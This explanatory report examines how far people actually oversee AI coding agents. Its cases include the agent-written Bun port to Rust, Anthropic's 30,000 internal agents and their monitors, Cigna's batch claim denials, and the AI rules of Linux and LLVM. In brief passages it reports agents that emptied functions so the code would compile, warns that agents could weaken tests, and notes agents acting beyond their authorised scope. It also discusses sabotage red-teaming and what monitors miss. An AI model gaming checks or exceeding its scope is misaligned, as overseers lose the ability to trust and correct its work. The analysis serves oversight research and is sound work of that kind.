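| Zig original, without comments | 535,496 | 1,785 | 223 |
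| Rust version, July 2026 | about 780,000 | 2,600 | 325 |
| Rust code inside `unsafe` blocks | about 27,000 | 90 | 11 |

At this rate, Sumner could have read about 26,000 lines in 11 eight-hour days, or 3 percent of the Rust version. Reading around the clock, he would have reached 10 percent. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take a person more than four hours to read.

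Sumner says he checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two versions and enforcing the guides, and that he read "a lot of the code" with the Zig and Rust side by side. He doesn't claim to have read everything. He had written the first version of Bun, so he could probably compare familiar code faster than 300 lines an hour. But even at 1,000 lines an hour, reading the whole Rust version would have taken him more than three months of working days.

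Ten engineers could still have read all the code in six or seven weeks, with about half the total effort Sumner estimated for a rewrite by hand. But that would have used up much of the saving and delayed the merge, and he judged that he had better ways to check the code.

### Comparing behaviour

His argument was a good one for translated code. Suppose the library wants its `late_fee` function in Rust. A computer can run the old and new versions on about four million combinations, covering every delay from 0 to 400 days and every price from 0 to 100 dollars, and report any difference. No reader of the ten lines could be as thorough. The comparison works because the old function supplies the expected answer in every case. Both versions will let people keep donated books for free, but that isn't a fault in the translation, which only has to behave as before.

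Bun is too large for anyone to try every input, but its developers had spent years building up a collection of tests. They had written these in TypeScript, so the agents could run them unchanged on the Rust version. Because the new files mirrored the old ones, reviewing agents could also compare them one by one. The Rust compiler checked every line for a class of error that human readers easily miss. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (AkitaOnRails, 2026) defends the port on these grounds, as a disciplined procedure with a written guide, a trial run and repeated corrections.

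Outsiders could also check how the Rust version behaved. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, tested it on a known memory leak. The Zig version passed 900 megabytes after about 96 repetitions, while the Rust version stayed below 120 megabytes for 4,096 repetitions. Another fault, in which database connections froze after a pause, also disappeared. Anthropic switched Claude Code to the Rust version in June, and according to Sumner, hardly anyone noticed. The software developer Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code.

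### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all of which the team had fixed. They had got past the compiler, the tests and the reviewing agents. One of them is easy to reproduce in Python:

```python
assert save_fee(borrower, fee)
```

This line saves a fee and stops the program if saving fails. But Python has an option that skips every `assert`, and with it the library would save no fees. In Bun, the original Zig check always ran, but the agents replaced it with a Rust check that the compiler leaves out of the released program. The check also did some necessary work, so leaving it out broke automatic page updates for some developers. The two lines look almost the same, so a person comparing them could easily have missed the difference.

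Another fault would have shown anyone reading the code that the work was unfinished, even if they didn't understand the design. Bun stores file names in blocks of memory, and the agents had set the size of certain blocks to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment marking this as temporary until a later phase. This reduced the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Evidently no test used enough files to reveal the fault.

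Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig and had long disliked the quality of Bun's code, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* to relying on the tests at all. He asks why a test suite that had let so many bugs through in Zig should be good enough for a million unreviewed lines of Rust. The tests only had to show that Bun still behaved as before, while the compiler dealt with many of the old memory errors, which partly answers his question. But a suite that missed old bugs in rarely used parts of Bun will miss new ones there too. Liu (2026), a developer writing two days after the merge, says such bugs are likely in error handling, under extreme load and in simultaneous operations.

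A close translation can also introduce new errors. As a commenter on Hacker News pointed out, Zig and Rust have different rules about memory, so a line that was valid in one can be invalid in the other. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes a bug report, filed in the days after the merge, about a file-path function that let code Rust treated as safe refer to memory the program had already freed. The proposed fix marked the function as `unsafe`, which warns programmers but leaves them responsible for using it correctly.

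A week after the merge, Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks and estimated that the team could replace about 9,300 of them with safe code. It also listed functions that were declared safe but weren't. In July, Sumner still counted about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`. These blocks would have been a sensible place to start reading, because the compiler's guarantees are weakest there and one engineer could read all the lines in them in 11 days. Checking them would take longer, because whether a block is correct can depend on the code that uses it.

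Tests also prove little if agents can change them. Sumner reports that agents skipped or deleted none of Bun's tests. Still, the same agents had made code compile by emptying functions, and an agent told to fix a failing test could similarly weaken the test instead of fixing the code. During a port, a team can forbid changes to the tests, because the correct behaviour stays the same. That doesn't work for a new feature. When the library stops charging for closed days, some old tests have to change, and somebody has to decide whether each changed test follows the new rule or hides a mistake.

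### Reviewers that share a model with the author

Two agents reviewed every line of the translation before any person saw it. Sumner showed them the changed lines without the author's reasoning and told them to assume that the code was wrong. In one example, the new code asked a library to close a connection and then immediately freed the connection's memory. The library finishes closing a moment later, so it would have used memory that was no longer valid and then tried to free it again. The code compiled and looked plausible. A reviewer had to know how the library works to spot the fault, and a test might have missed it because such crashes can depend on timing.

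An AI reviewer can therefore find subtle faults, and do so faster than any person could. Sumner's three published examples don't show what share of the faults the reviewers found, or how often they raised false alarms. A company could learn more by running its AI reviewer on old changes that later caused trouble, as Anthropic has done with its own.

Hiding the author's reasoning keeps the reviewer from being talked into a bad idea, but it doesn't help when author and reviewer are both Claude and misunderstand the same thing. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20 of 100 faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, about four faults get past both. If they always miss the same 20, the second reviewer catches nothing new. Bun's reviewers were probably somewhere in between, since both overlooked the misleading check and the block size of 64. A reviewer built on another company's model might miss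 different faults, although models trained on much the same code may share some errors.

No model would supply facts that nobody has written down, such as why the library gives three free days. Even a perfect AI reviewer would not teach the team anything about its code unless somebody read its review comments.

### Who understands Bun now

Sumner argues that the team lost no understanding, because anyone who knew the Zig code can follow its Rust translation. That is plausible for the version he merged. In Naur's terms, the team could keep its theory of the program because the design stayed the same. The similarity would not have helped a team that had never understood the Zig version.

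The resemblance will fade, since the team plans to turn the translation into more typical Rust. Agents also make most of the changes now. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counted 15,800 commits by Bun's automated account in a single month, against 790 under Sumner's name. He quotes Sumner as saying that most pull requests used to come from people prompting Claude and now come from "Claude prompting Claude". More than 5,000 pull requests were open. Piirainen was a disappointed user, and commit counts don't show what anyone understands, but no team can closely read thousands of changes a month.

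The delays also annoyed him. Sumner had promised the first stable Rust version for 7 July, and it came out on 20 August. The announcement, *Bun 1.4* (Sumner, ciro and colleagues, 2026), reports more than 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3 and much lower memory use. *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) fixed another 202 issues in September, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) fixed 166 in October. These totals don't distinguish bugs introduced by the port from older ones, so they don't measure how good the translation was. The pace of the fixes does show that people and agents together can still change Bun quickly. Nobody has tested whether a person could find the cause of a serious failure after the agents had given a wrong diagnosis.

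Some developers preferred to continue with the Zig code. OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig*, a Russian news report, describes two such projects. In Cruller, a person makes the design decisions and reviews the code, and the project keeps only the part of Bun that runs finished programs. The developer of Buz opposes AI-written code but plans to clean up the Zig code with AI tools, because he thinks it contains about 600,000 lines of "AI slop" that nobody could sort out by hand. If he is even partly right, Bun's owners already had code they could not fully follow when Sumner began the port.

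Sumner evidently expected to need people who understand the new code. OpenNET reported in May that when he announced the move to Rust, he was also looking for engineers with more than five years of experience in C, C++ or Rust.

### New software that nobody reads

Ports seem to suit agents well. According to Anthropic, individual developers at the company used Claude to migrate ten code packages in a month, some with hundreds of thousands of lines. In each case, a working program already showed what the new one should do. For new software, somebody first has to decide what counts as correct, and the tests can cover only what has been decided.

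StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling access to computer systems, nevertheless builds new programs without its engineers reading the code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) says the team's rules forbid humans to write or review code. People describe what the software should do and which situations it must handle. Agents then write the code, run it and revise it until the results are good enough. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer.

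According to *Software Factory paradigm*, the team keeps its test scenarios outside the codebase so that agents can't write code that merely passes them. The team also estimates how often a real user would be satisfied, not just whether tests pass. According to Aktagon's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), agents built working imitations of outside services such as Slack, and the team runs thousands of scenarios an hour against them.

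Hidden scenarios protect against an agent that games the tests, but they don't cover situations that nobody thought of, such as a donated book without a price. If an agent misunderstands how a payment service handles refunds, it may also build the same mistake into both the library's program and the imitation of that service. The tests will then pass, and the mistake will show up only when the library processes a real refund. Aktagon makes a similar point about AI that both writes code and judges it.

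Outside evidence about the results is limited. Willison saw a demonstration in October 2025, about three months after the team of three started, and later wrote about it. A demonstration can show that software works, but not how often it fails in use. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a legal analysis that did not test the software, examines who would be responsible for a failure when no person reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the imitation service.

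In 2026, OpenAI described a related way of working that it called "harness engineering", and this too is a company's account of its own work. Osmani (2026) explains in *Own the Outer Loop* that the harness is everything around the model that lets it work safely, including its tools, permissions and tests. He accepts that people need not follow each step an agent takes. He says they should set its limits, inspect samples of its work and decide what to release, and they must be able to explain why a change was safe.

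Sumner could give such an explanation for most of the port by pointing to the old program, more than a million checks with the same results, and a list of the places where the compiler's guarantees did not apply. An owner of new software that nobody has read can point only to the scenarios someone thought of. If a borrower disputes a fee that no scenario covers, the owner has to ask an agent what the code does, and has no older version to compare the answer with.

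## Human oversight of coding agents inside AI companies

AI companies use coding agents to build new models, which then run the next agents. A fault in the code that trains or tests a model can affect whatever people and agents later build with that model, whereas a fault in the library's fee function loses the library money until somebody repairs it.

Suppose an agent writes a script to measure how often a new model gives dangerous answers in 1,000 test conversations. The script skips 100 conversations in which the model took too long to reply. It finds nine dangerous answers in the other 900 and reports a rate of 1 percent. The skipped conversations contain 20 more, so the true rate is 2.9 percent. The company approves the model because of the low reported rate, then uses it to write the next safety test and review other agents' code. To notice the problem, someone has to understand that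 the script leaves out the slow conversations.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a more serious possibility, that the unintended behaviour today's models occasionally show could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a similar warning from the filing, which calls flaws passed on to future models "difficult to detect or remediate". Companies routinely list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning shows that Anthropic takes the mechanism seriously but does not indicate how likely it is. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that agents did act outside their authorised scope in 2026 before staff noticed.

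### What Anthropic reports about its code

Anthropic has published more than most companies about human oversight of coding agents, but its figures are self-reported and describe a product it sells. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code the company merged into production in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic calls the figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and the lines not credited to Claude include files that other tools generated.

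In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, agrees, but he calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he notes that only Claude checked his mathematics.

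For reviewers, the number of lines matters more than the productivity gain. An engineer who spent eight hours a week reading colleagues' changes in 2024 would need 64 hours a week to read eight times as much at the same speed. Anthropic says human review became a bottleneck, but it doesn't say how long changes wait for review or what share of them a person reads in full.

As evidence that Claude's code works, the company says that staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judges the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Better code would raise the success rate, but less checking could also contribute, since engineers who don't read the code have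 fewer reasons to correct it.

Anthropic's evidence that people can understand the code is weaker. In late 2025, many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code. By mid-2026, many thought it was about as good, though not all agreed. These opinions are about how readable the code is and don't show that its owners have read it.

In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. If checking the fixes properly took only a tenth of that time, it would still take almost five months. The engineer could confirm the main result by counting errors, but the count doesn't show whether the fixes had side effects elsewhere.

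One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Another had written no code for about five months. Anthropic selected these remarks from internal discussions, so they can't show how common such experiences are.

Anthropic also has an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. That is useful for a check that takes little human time. Anthropic presents the bugs as mistakes its engineers had overlooked in their own code, so the reviewer may do better or worse on faults that Claude introduces. The article doesn't give a rate of false alarms, which take up engineers' time.

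### 30,000 agents and an unknown number of supervisors

In September 2026, Anthropic published a second set of figures. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Anthropic also rated its research and development tasks on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude "led" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company based its ratings on internal records such as Slack messages.

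The definition of a task that Claude "leads" includes supervision, so the 26 percent figure doesn't measure how good the supervision is. A task may count whether the researcher checks every step or only glances at the result before approving it.

The span of control is also unknown. Even the average number of agents per person can't be calculated, because the reports by Raj, Mint and CNA, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, don't include the number of people supervising the 30,000 agents. At three agents each, the usual number for most of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed, 30,000 agents would need 10,000 people on duty at all times.

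The company's total headcount would not be enough to work out how many agents each person supervises, because some employees run no agents and an agent may take its instructions from another agent. An average could also hide large differences. If 1,000 people supervised the 30,000 agents, the average would be 30 each, but 900 of them might have three agents and the other 100 might have 273. A more informative figure would be the number of running agents each person is responsible for, including those started by other agents, with typical and extreme cases reported separately. Like fan-out, this figure would not measure how well people understand the work.

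Automated systems do most of the monitoring. According to Raj, one monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and a second system examines the agents' activity afterwards. In August, the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions, and the first monitor blocked about 21,000 of them, or one in 47,000. The second flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent go to a person.

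People therefore see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts through this process. Reviewing every decision for just one second would take more than 1,100 people working eight hours a day, every day of the month. Choosing cases automatically is the only practical way to cover so much activity, and 50 cases a week is few enough for people to study each one closely.

But a monitor checks for actions that seem dangerous or forbidden. It would probably pass the script that skipped slow conversations, because writing that script was an ordinary, authorised task. The problem is that the script's result leaves out the slow conversations, and the person who asked for the test is better placed than a monitor to notice this.

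### What METR found inside Anthropic

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a report that METR, an organization outside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 after an 11-week investigation. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants. METR saw some signs that work done entirely by AI would soon play a larger role.

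METR also found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This is surprising because Anthropic had called human review a bottleneck in June. Review may have become faster, or people may be reviewing a smaller share of the code. Review could also be slowing the engineers down without limiting how quickly the models improve. These explanations have different implications for oversight, and outsiders can't tell which is right. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

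ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepts that the many redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help others accelerate. He promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

Six METR researchers also have employee-level access to Anthropic under a separate arrangement. They evaluate the company and don't supervise its agents, so they shouldn't be counted when calculating how many agents each person supervises. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says six people can't audit such a company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

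### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes what these disclosures leave out by defining oversight as understanding combined with informed control. People oversee AI development to the extent that they understand the process and use that understanding to get the results they want, for instance by checking an agent's output for errors. Oversight is incomplete when a manager can stop any agent but doesn't know what the agents are doing, or when an engineer sees a fault in a training run but can't stop it.

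How much oversight a company needs depends on how often its agents make mistakes, how much they produce, and how much harm a mistake could do. Chan and colleagues call the shortfall the oversight gap:

```text
oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved
```

They also distinguish the oversight a company achieves from its capacity for oversight, which includes expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. A company can have enough experts to check its agents' work but assign those experts to other tasks because checking is expensive.

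Agents can affect both how much oversight is needed and how much is achieved. They may improve oversight by freeing researchers from routine work, leaving detailed logs and helping find faults. But they also produce more work to check, and researchers who no longer write code themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to recognise errors. If progress speeds up, each decision may also have larger consequences.

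A company can therefore improve its oversight while the gap grows. Suppose a team needs 40 hours of careful checking a week and does 30, leaving a gap of ten hours. Its agents then quadruple their output, so it needs 160 hours of checking. The team doubles its checking time to 60 hours, and better tools make each hour twice as effective, so its checking is now equivalent to 120 hours with the old tools. The team does four times as much oversight, but the gap has grown from ten hours to 40.

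Hours are only a proxy for oversight, which has no unit of its own. People also disagree about how much oversight a company needs, so Chan and colleagues look at whether the need is rising or falling. They propose 14 metrics and recommend reading several together, because no single metric reliably tracks the gap between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it has.

### How researchers spend their time

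One metric is how researchers divide their working time. Software on their computers would classify their activity, perhaps with the help of an AI model. It would separate writing code and designing experiments from instructing agents and reviewing and debugging their output. The company would publish the average and median share of time for each activity.

This would show whether people spend any time on oversight, which the count of 30,000 agents doesn't, but not how well they use that time. The software can't detect whether someone is reading carefully or is too tired to concentrate, and it doesn't record a researcher working out the problem on a walk. Employees may also object to having their screens monitored. Chan and colleagues add that the shares can shift simply because the company's priorities have changed.

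The share of time researchers spend on review means little unless the company also publishes how much code there was to review. If that share doubled while agents produced eight times as much code, the published figure would look like an improvement, but each line would get a quarter as much review time as before. Anthropic's June article has no figures on how staff divide their time, and the news reports on its September disclosure mention none.

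### AI in high-stakes decisions

Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey each time a company makes an important decision, such as whether to start a large training run, which team gets computing power, or whether to release a model. Staff would report whether an AI system proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They would also say how important its contribution was and how they had checked it.

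The company would first have to decide which decisions the survey should cover, and could then add it to its existing approval process. The answers would still be subjective. Researchers might play down the AI's role to protect their reputations, and the survey would not show whether a decision was good. An AI recommendation that people adopted unchanged is as hard to interpret as a code review approval without comments.

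Anthropic's 26 percent is the closest public figure, but it measures who does the work and shows little about the stakes. Chan and colleagues expect companies to treat the survey results as highly sensitive because the results would reveal strategy, and suggest that governments collect them in confidence.

An experiment by Anthropic shows why people need to check such recommendations one by one. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had chosen a direction that led to a detour. It asked its models to suggest the next step, and another Claude model compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated the best model's suggestion as better 64 percent of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20 percent of the time. A researcher who always followed the model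 would avoid some detours but abandon many good ideas, and she can't know in advance whether her own choice will lead to a detour.

### Looking back at what review missed

A third metric is the defect rate in agents' work after different levels of review. To measure it, a company would draw random samples of pull requests, analyses of experiments and records of how agents had monitored training runs. For each item, it would record whether a person had reviewed it, how thoroughly, and with how much help from AI. It would also record any defects, how serious they were and when somebody found them.

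Chan and colleagues consider this the most laborious oversight metric they recommend to companies. Many files are written partly by humans and partly by AI, so the company needs a system for labelling them. People can usually agree on whether code has a defect, but they are more likely to disagree about an analysis of an experiment. One company may also count a glance as a review, while another counts only a detailed audit.

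Comparing defect rates in reviewed and unreviewed changes can make review look harmful. Suppose people closely review 100 difficult changes and let 100 simple ones through unread, and ten of the reviewed changes and two of the unread ones have defects. The reviewed changes are five times as likely to be faulty because the company sensibly chose to review the difficult ones. Randomly choosing which changes of similar difficulty get closer review would solve this problem.

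The results, like a count of reverts, include only defects that somebody notices, so the script that skips slow conversations could count as defect-free. Anthropic's test of its automated reviewer is the nearest published example, but it began with bugs that had already caused incidents. The test can't show how many defects remain in the rest of the code or how many a human reviewer would have caught.

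### What the other metrics would add

Several of the remaining metrics also bear on oversight:

| Metric | Data it needs | How it could mislead | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Regular answers about how much AI helps with each task, including review | People misjudge their own productivity | Anthropic staff estimated 4 times the output in March 2026 (median) |
| Red-teaming of oversight | A copy of the company's systems, and a model told to sabotage work there | The copy is less realistic, and a model may act differently without such orders | Related tests exist, but may not match real workflows |
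| Subversion incidents | Records of real attempts by AI systems to undermine research, with causes and severity | Agents may hide attempts, and honest mistakes can look like sabotage | OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September |
| Permission lists | Which actions agents may take alone and which need a person's approval | A person may approve without looking | Anthropic says a monitor screens every action, but not which ones need a person |
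| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers in each team | Hiring also depends on money and strategy | Outsiders can estimate some of it from sites such as LinkedIn |

Staff surveys are the easiest to run, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) warns that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In the November report, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier. Neither result measures how well people check the agents' work.

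OpenAI plans to regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour, according to CNA. An increase in reported incidents could mean that agents misbehave more or that staff detect more of their misbehaviour, and a company that monitors its agents poorly may report none. Anthropic's blocked decisions aren't a count of subversion, because a monitor may also stop an agent that has misunderstood its task.

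Red-teaming is closest to the Rostock experiment, because the company knows what sabotage it has hidden and can calculate how much of it the overseers find. But the result combines detections by people and automated monitors, so if together they detect 90 percent of the sabotage, the monitors may have found all of that 90 percent.

Chan and colleagues make understanding half of their definition, but none of the 14 metrics directly tests whether a person understands a particular piece of an agent's work. For each change in the retrospective samples, a company could give the person who approved it a short quiz before anyone looks for defects. It could publish the share of correct answers without revealing any code.

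## When the person who signs off has not understood the work

Company records seldom show how long someone thought before approving a decision, but internal documents at the American health insurer Cigna did. In March 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

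### Refusals in batches

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system uses software to compare each bill with a list of the diagnoses for which the company considers a test or treatment necessary. Cigna pays if the diagnosis is on the list, and otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer. Former employees told ProPublica that these doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

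At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Spending one minute on each would have required about 16 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, who led the team that developed the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one would probably have required a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

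Cigna rejects this account. It describes PxDx as a simple way of matching codes for about 50 cheap tests and procedures, without artificial intelligence. The company says it denies nobody care because patients have already been treated when their claims are reviewed, and a physician can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It also says it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that go through the process. That figure describes how the software sorts claims and doesn't show how often a doctor disagreed with a refusal the software had proposed.

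Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients said Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge found that no reasonable reading of the policies would let an algorithm make the decision while a doctor merely "pushes the button". California law also allows only qualified health professionals to refuse requests on grounds of medical necessity, and he wrote that doctors who allegedly spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

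At this stage of a lawsuit, the judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so nobody has yet proved the 1.2-second figure in court. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the figure inaccurate and says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a refusal. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and the patients planned to ask the court in October to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected.

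### Signs of nominal accountability

An outsider can look for signs that the person who signed off lacked the time, knowledge or power to judge the work, but can't see directly whether that person was accountable in name only.

Review time is the easiest to check, because a record can show that it was too short. A developer who approves a 61-line change 20 seconds after opening it would have had to read about 11,000 lines an hour to read it all. That was the median size of a change in April 2026 at the company that He and colleagues studied. A long interval doesn't show that the developer read the change, because they may have been doing something else.

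How much time a decision needs depends on what the person is deciding. A reviewer can approve renaming a function in 400 files by checking the renaming script and a few results, so the average time per file will be tiny. Cigna's best defence is similar. If experts have carefully listed the cases in which a vitamin D test is useful, another doctor needs little time to apply the list. But a signed refusal suggests that a doctor considered this particular patient, when the careful judgement was actually made in writing the list.

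The rejection rate is harder to interpret. Suppose an owner approves 200 changes in a row. If 5 percent of such changes contain a fault that a careful reader would notice, the chance that all 200 are free of such faults is about one in 28,000, so the owner has almost certainly missed some. If only one change in 200 has such a fault, the chance is 37 percent, and the 200 approvals are weak evidence that the owner missed anything. A company must therefore estimate how many faults there are to find, for example by planting some, before it can draw conclusions from its reviewers' rejection rate.

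Questions about a decision show whether the person who signed off understood it. A doctor who can explain why a particular patient did not need a test has judged the case. If the doctor can say only that the codes did not match, they are repeating the software's output, as is a developer who can say only that the tests passed. A short conversation before a merge, without tools, can reveal whether the developer understands the code.

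A reviewer with enough time and knowledge may still lack the power to stop the work. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, so a doctor who opened every file would have stood out as slow. Developers are in a similar position if their managers count merged pull requests. One could check whether a reviewer has this power by looking for a recent case in which they held up a release and management accepted the delay.

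### The rules of Linux and LLVM

Open-source projects had to write down what they expect of people who submit AI-written code, because anyone can send them a change and a few maintainers have to read it. The rules for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, are in *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* and *AI Coding Assistants*. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, has a single policy on AI tools.

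| | Linux kernel | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The person who submits the change and signs it off | The contributor, who always counts as the author |
| What they must read | All AI-generated code | All AI-generated code and text, before asking others to review it |
| Questions | They must understand and be able to defend everything they submit | They should be able to answer questions during review |
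| Disclosure | Which tools they used, for which parts, and the prompts or a summary of them | A label on contributions with a lot of AI-generated content |
| What agents may not do | Sign off changes or send in bug fixes themselves | Act in the project's online spaces without human approval |
| What maintainers can do | Ask for an explanation or extra testing, or reject the change | Ask the contributor to justify the change, and have moderators lock the discussion if it doesn't improve |

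The two sets of rules are similar, but a contributor could truthfully sign off on a Linux change without understanding it. By adding a "Signed-off-by" line, a contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a legal statement about the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Only a human can make that statement. The duty to understand the code comes from the guidelines.

LLVM's policy is meant to protect maintainers' time. Its "golden rule" is that a change should be worth more to the project than the time maintainers spend reviewing it. When someone submits AI output they haven't read, maintainers have to do the work the contributor skipped. LLVM calls such contributions "extractive". It advises newcomers to start with small changes they can fully understand, and forbids using AI tools on problems set aside for beginners to learn from. It also objects to contributors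 passing maintainers' comments to a language model, because nobody learns anything that way. The policy is recent, and in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, Kleckner (2026) was still discussing its wording with other developers in January.

Neither project tests whether contributors understand their code. A maintainer has to become suspicious, ask a question and judge the answer, which the contributor can ask an agent to write. The Linux rules came out of a meeting of maintainers in 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, the developer Sasha Levin promised to write them down but did not commit to enforcing them.

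The kernel's developers have had trouble even with disclosure, a simpler matter. Their rules used to require an "Assisted-by" line that named the AI model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026) proposed in *coding-assistants* that the line leave out the name, which he regarded as free advertising. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, pointed out in the same discussion that at least one maintainer was deleting these lines before accepting changes. Others wanted to abolish the requirement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in *Documentation* that he needed a signal that someone had used a language model so he could review the change accordingly. If people lied when he asked, he wrote, "that's on them". The latest version of *AI Coding Assistants* no longer covers the line, but the separate guidelines still ask contributors to disclose their tools.

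Both projects also value evidence that doesn't depend on reading the code. LLVM's example is a change that comes with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation preserves a program's behaviour. The kernel's instructions for AI assistants require them to try to reproduce any nontrivial bug, test the fix, and state what they could not test. A maintainer can check such evidence without relying on the contributor's honesty.

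These rules have some force because a maintainer loses little by refusing a stranger's change. An employee reviewing a colleague's work has a deadline and a manager who may want the change merged, so the same rules would have less force at a company unless it protected reviewers who reject changes.

### A more senior signature

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail business had called its engineers together after a series of outages, and that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the emphasis on AI, saying that only one of the incidents under review had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code.

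If Amazon is right about the causes, such a rule would have prevented few of these outages. In general, a senior engineer is more likely to know how a change could affect other systems, context that reviewers in the LeadDev survey often lacked. But senior engineers may not have time to review every change carefully. At the company He and colleagues studied, the average developer opened 44 pull requests a month. A senior engineer who signed off every change from six such developers would have to judge about 13 each working day, in addition to their own work. Under that load, the senior engineer could easily become as hasty as the first signatory, and each might rely on the other to have read the code.

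A narrower rule would be more realistic. The library could require a senior signature only for changes that affect payments or borrowers' personal data, and let Ana reject a change that is too long to judge. She would then have perhaps two changes a day to study closely.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act also relies on human oversight, but for other purposes. Article 14 requires companies that develop a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

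The two articles therefore cover knowledge and power, two of the things that Cigna's doctors allegedly lacked or could not use. They set no minimum time per decision and no maximum number of systems per person. The Act does specify how many people must check a match from systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though each could do so in a second.

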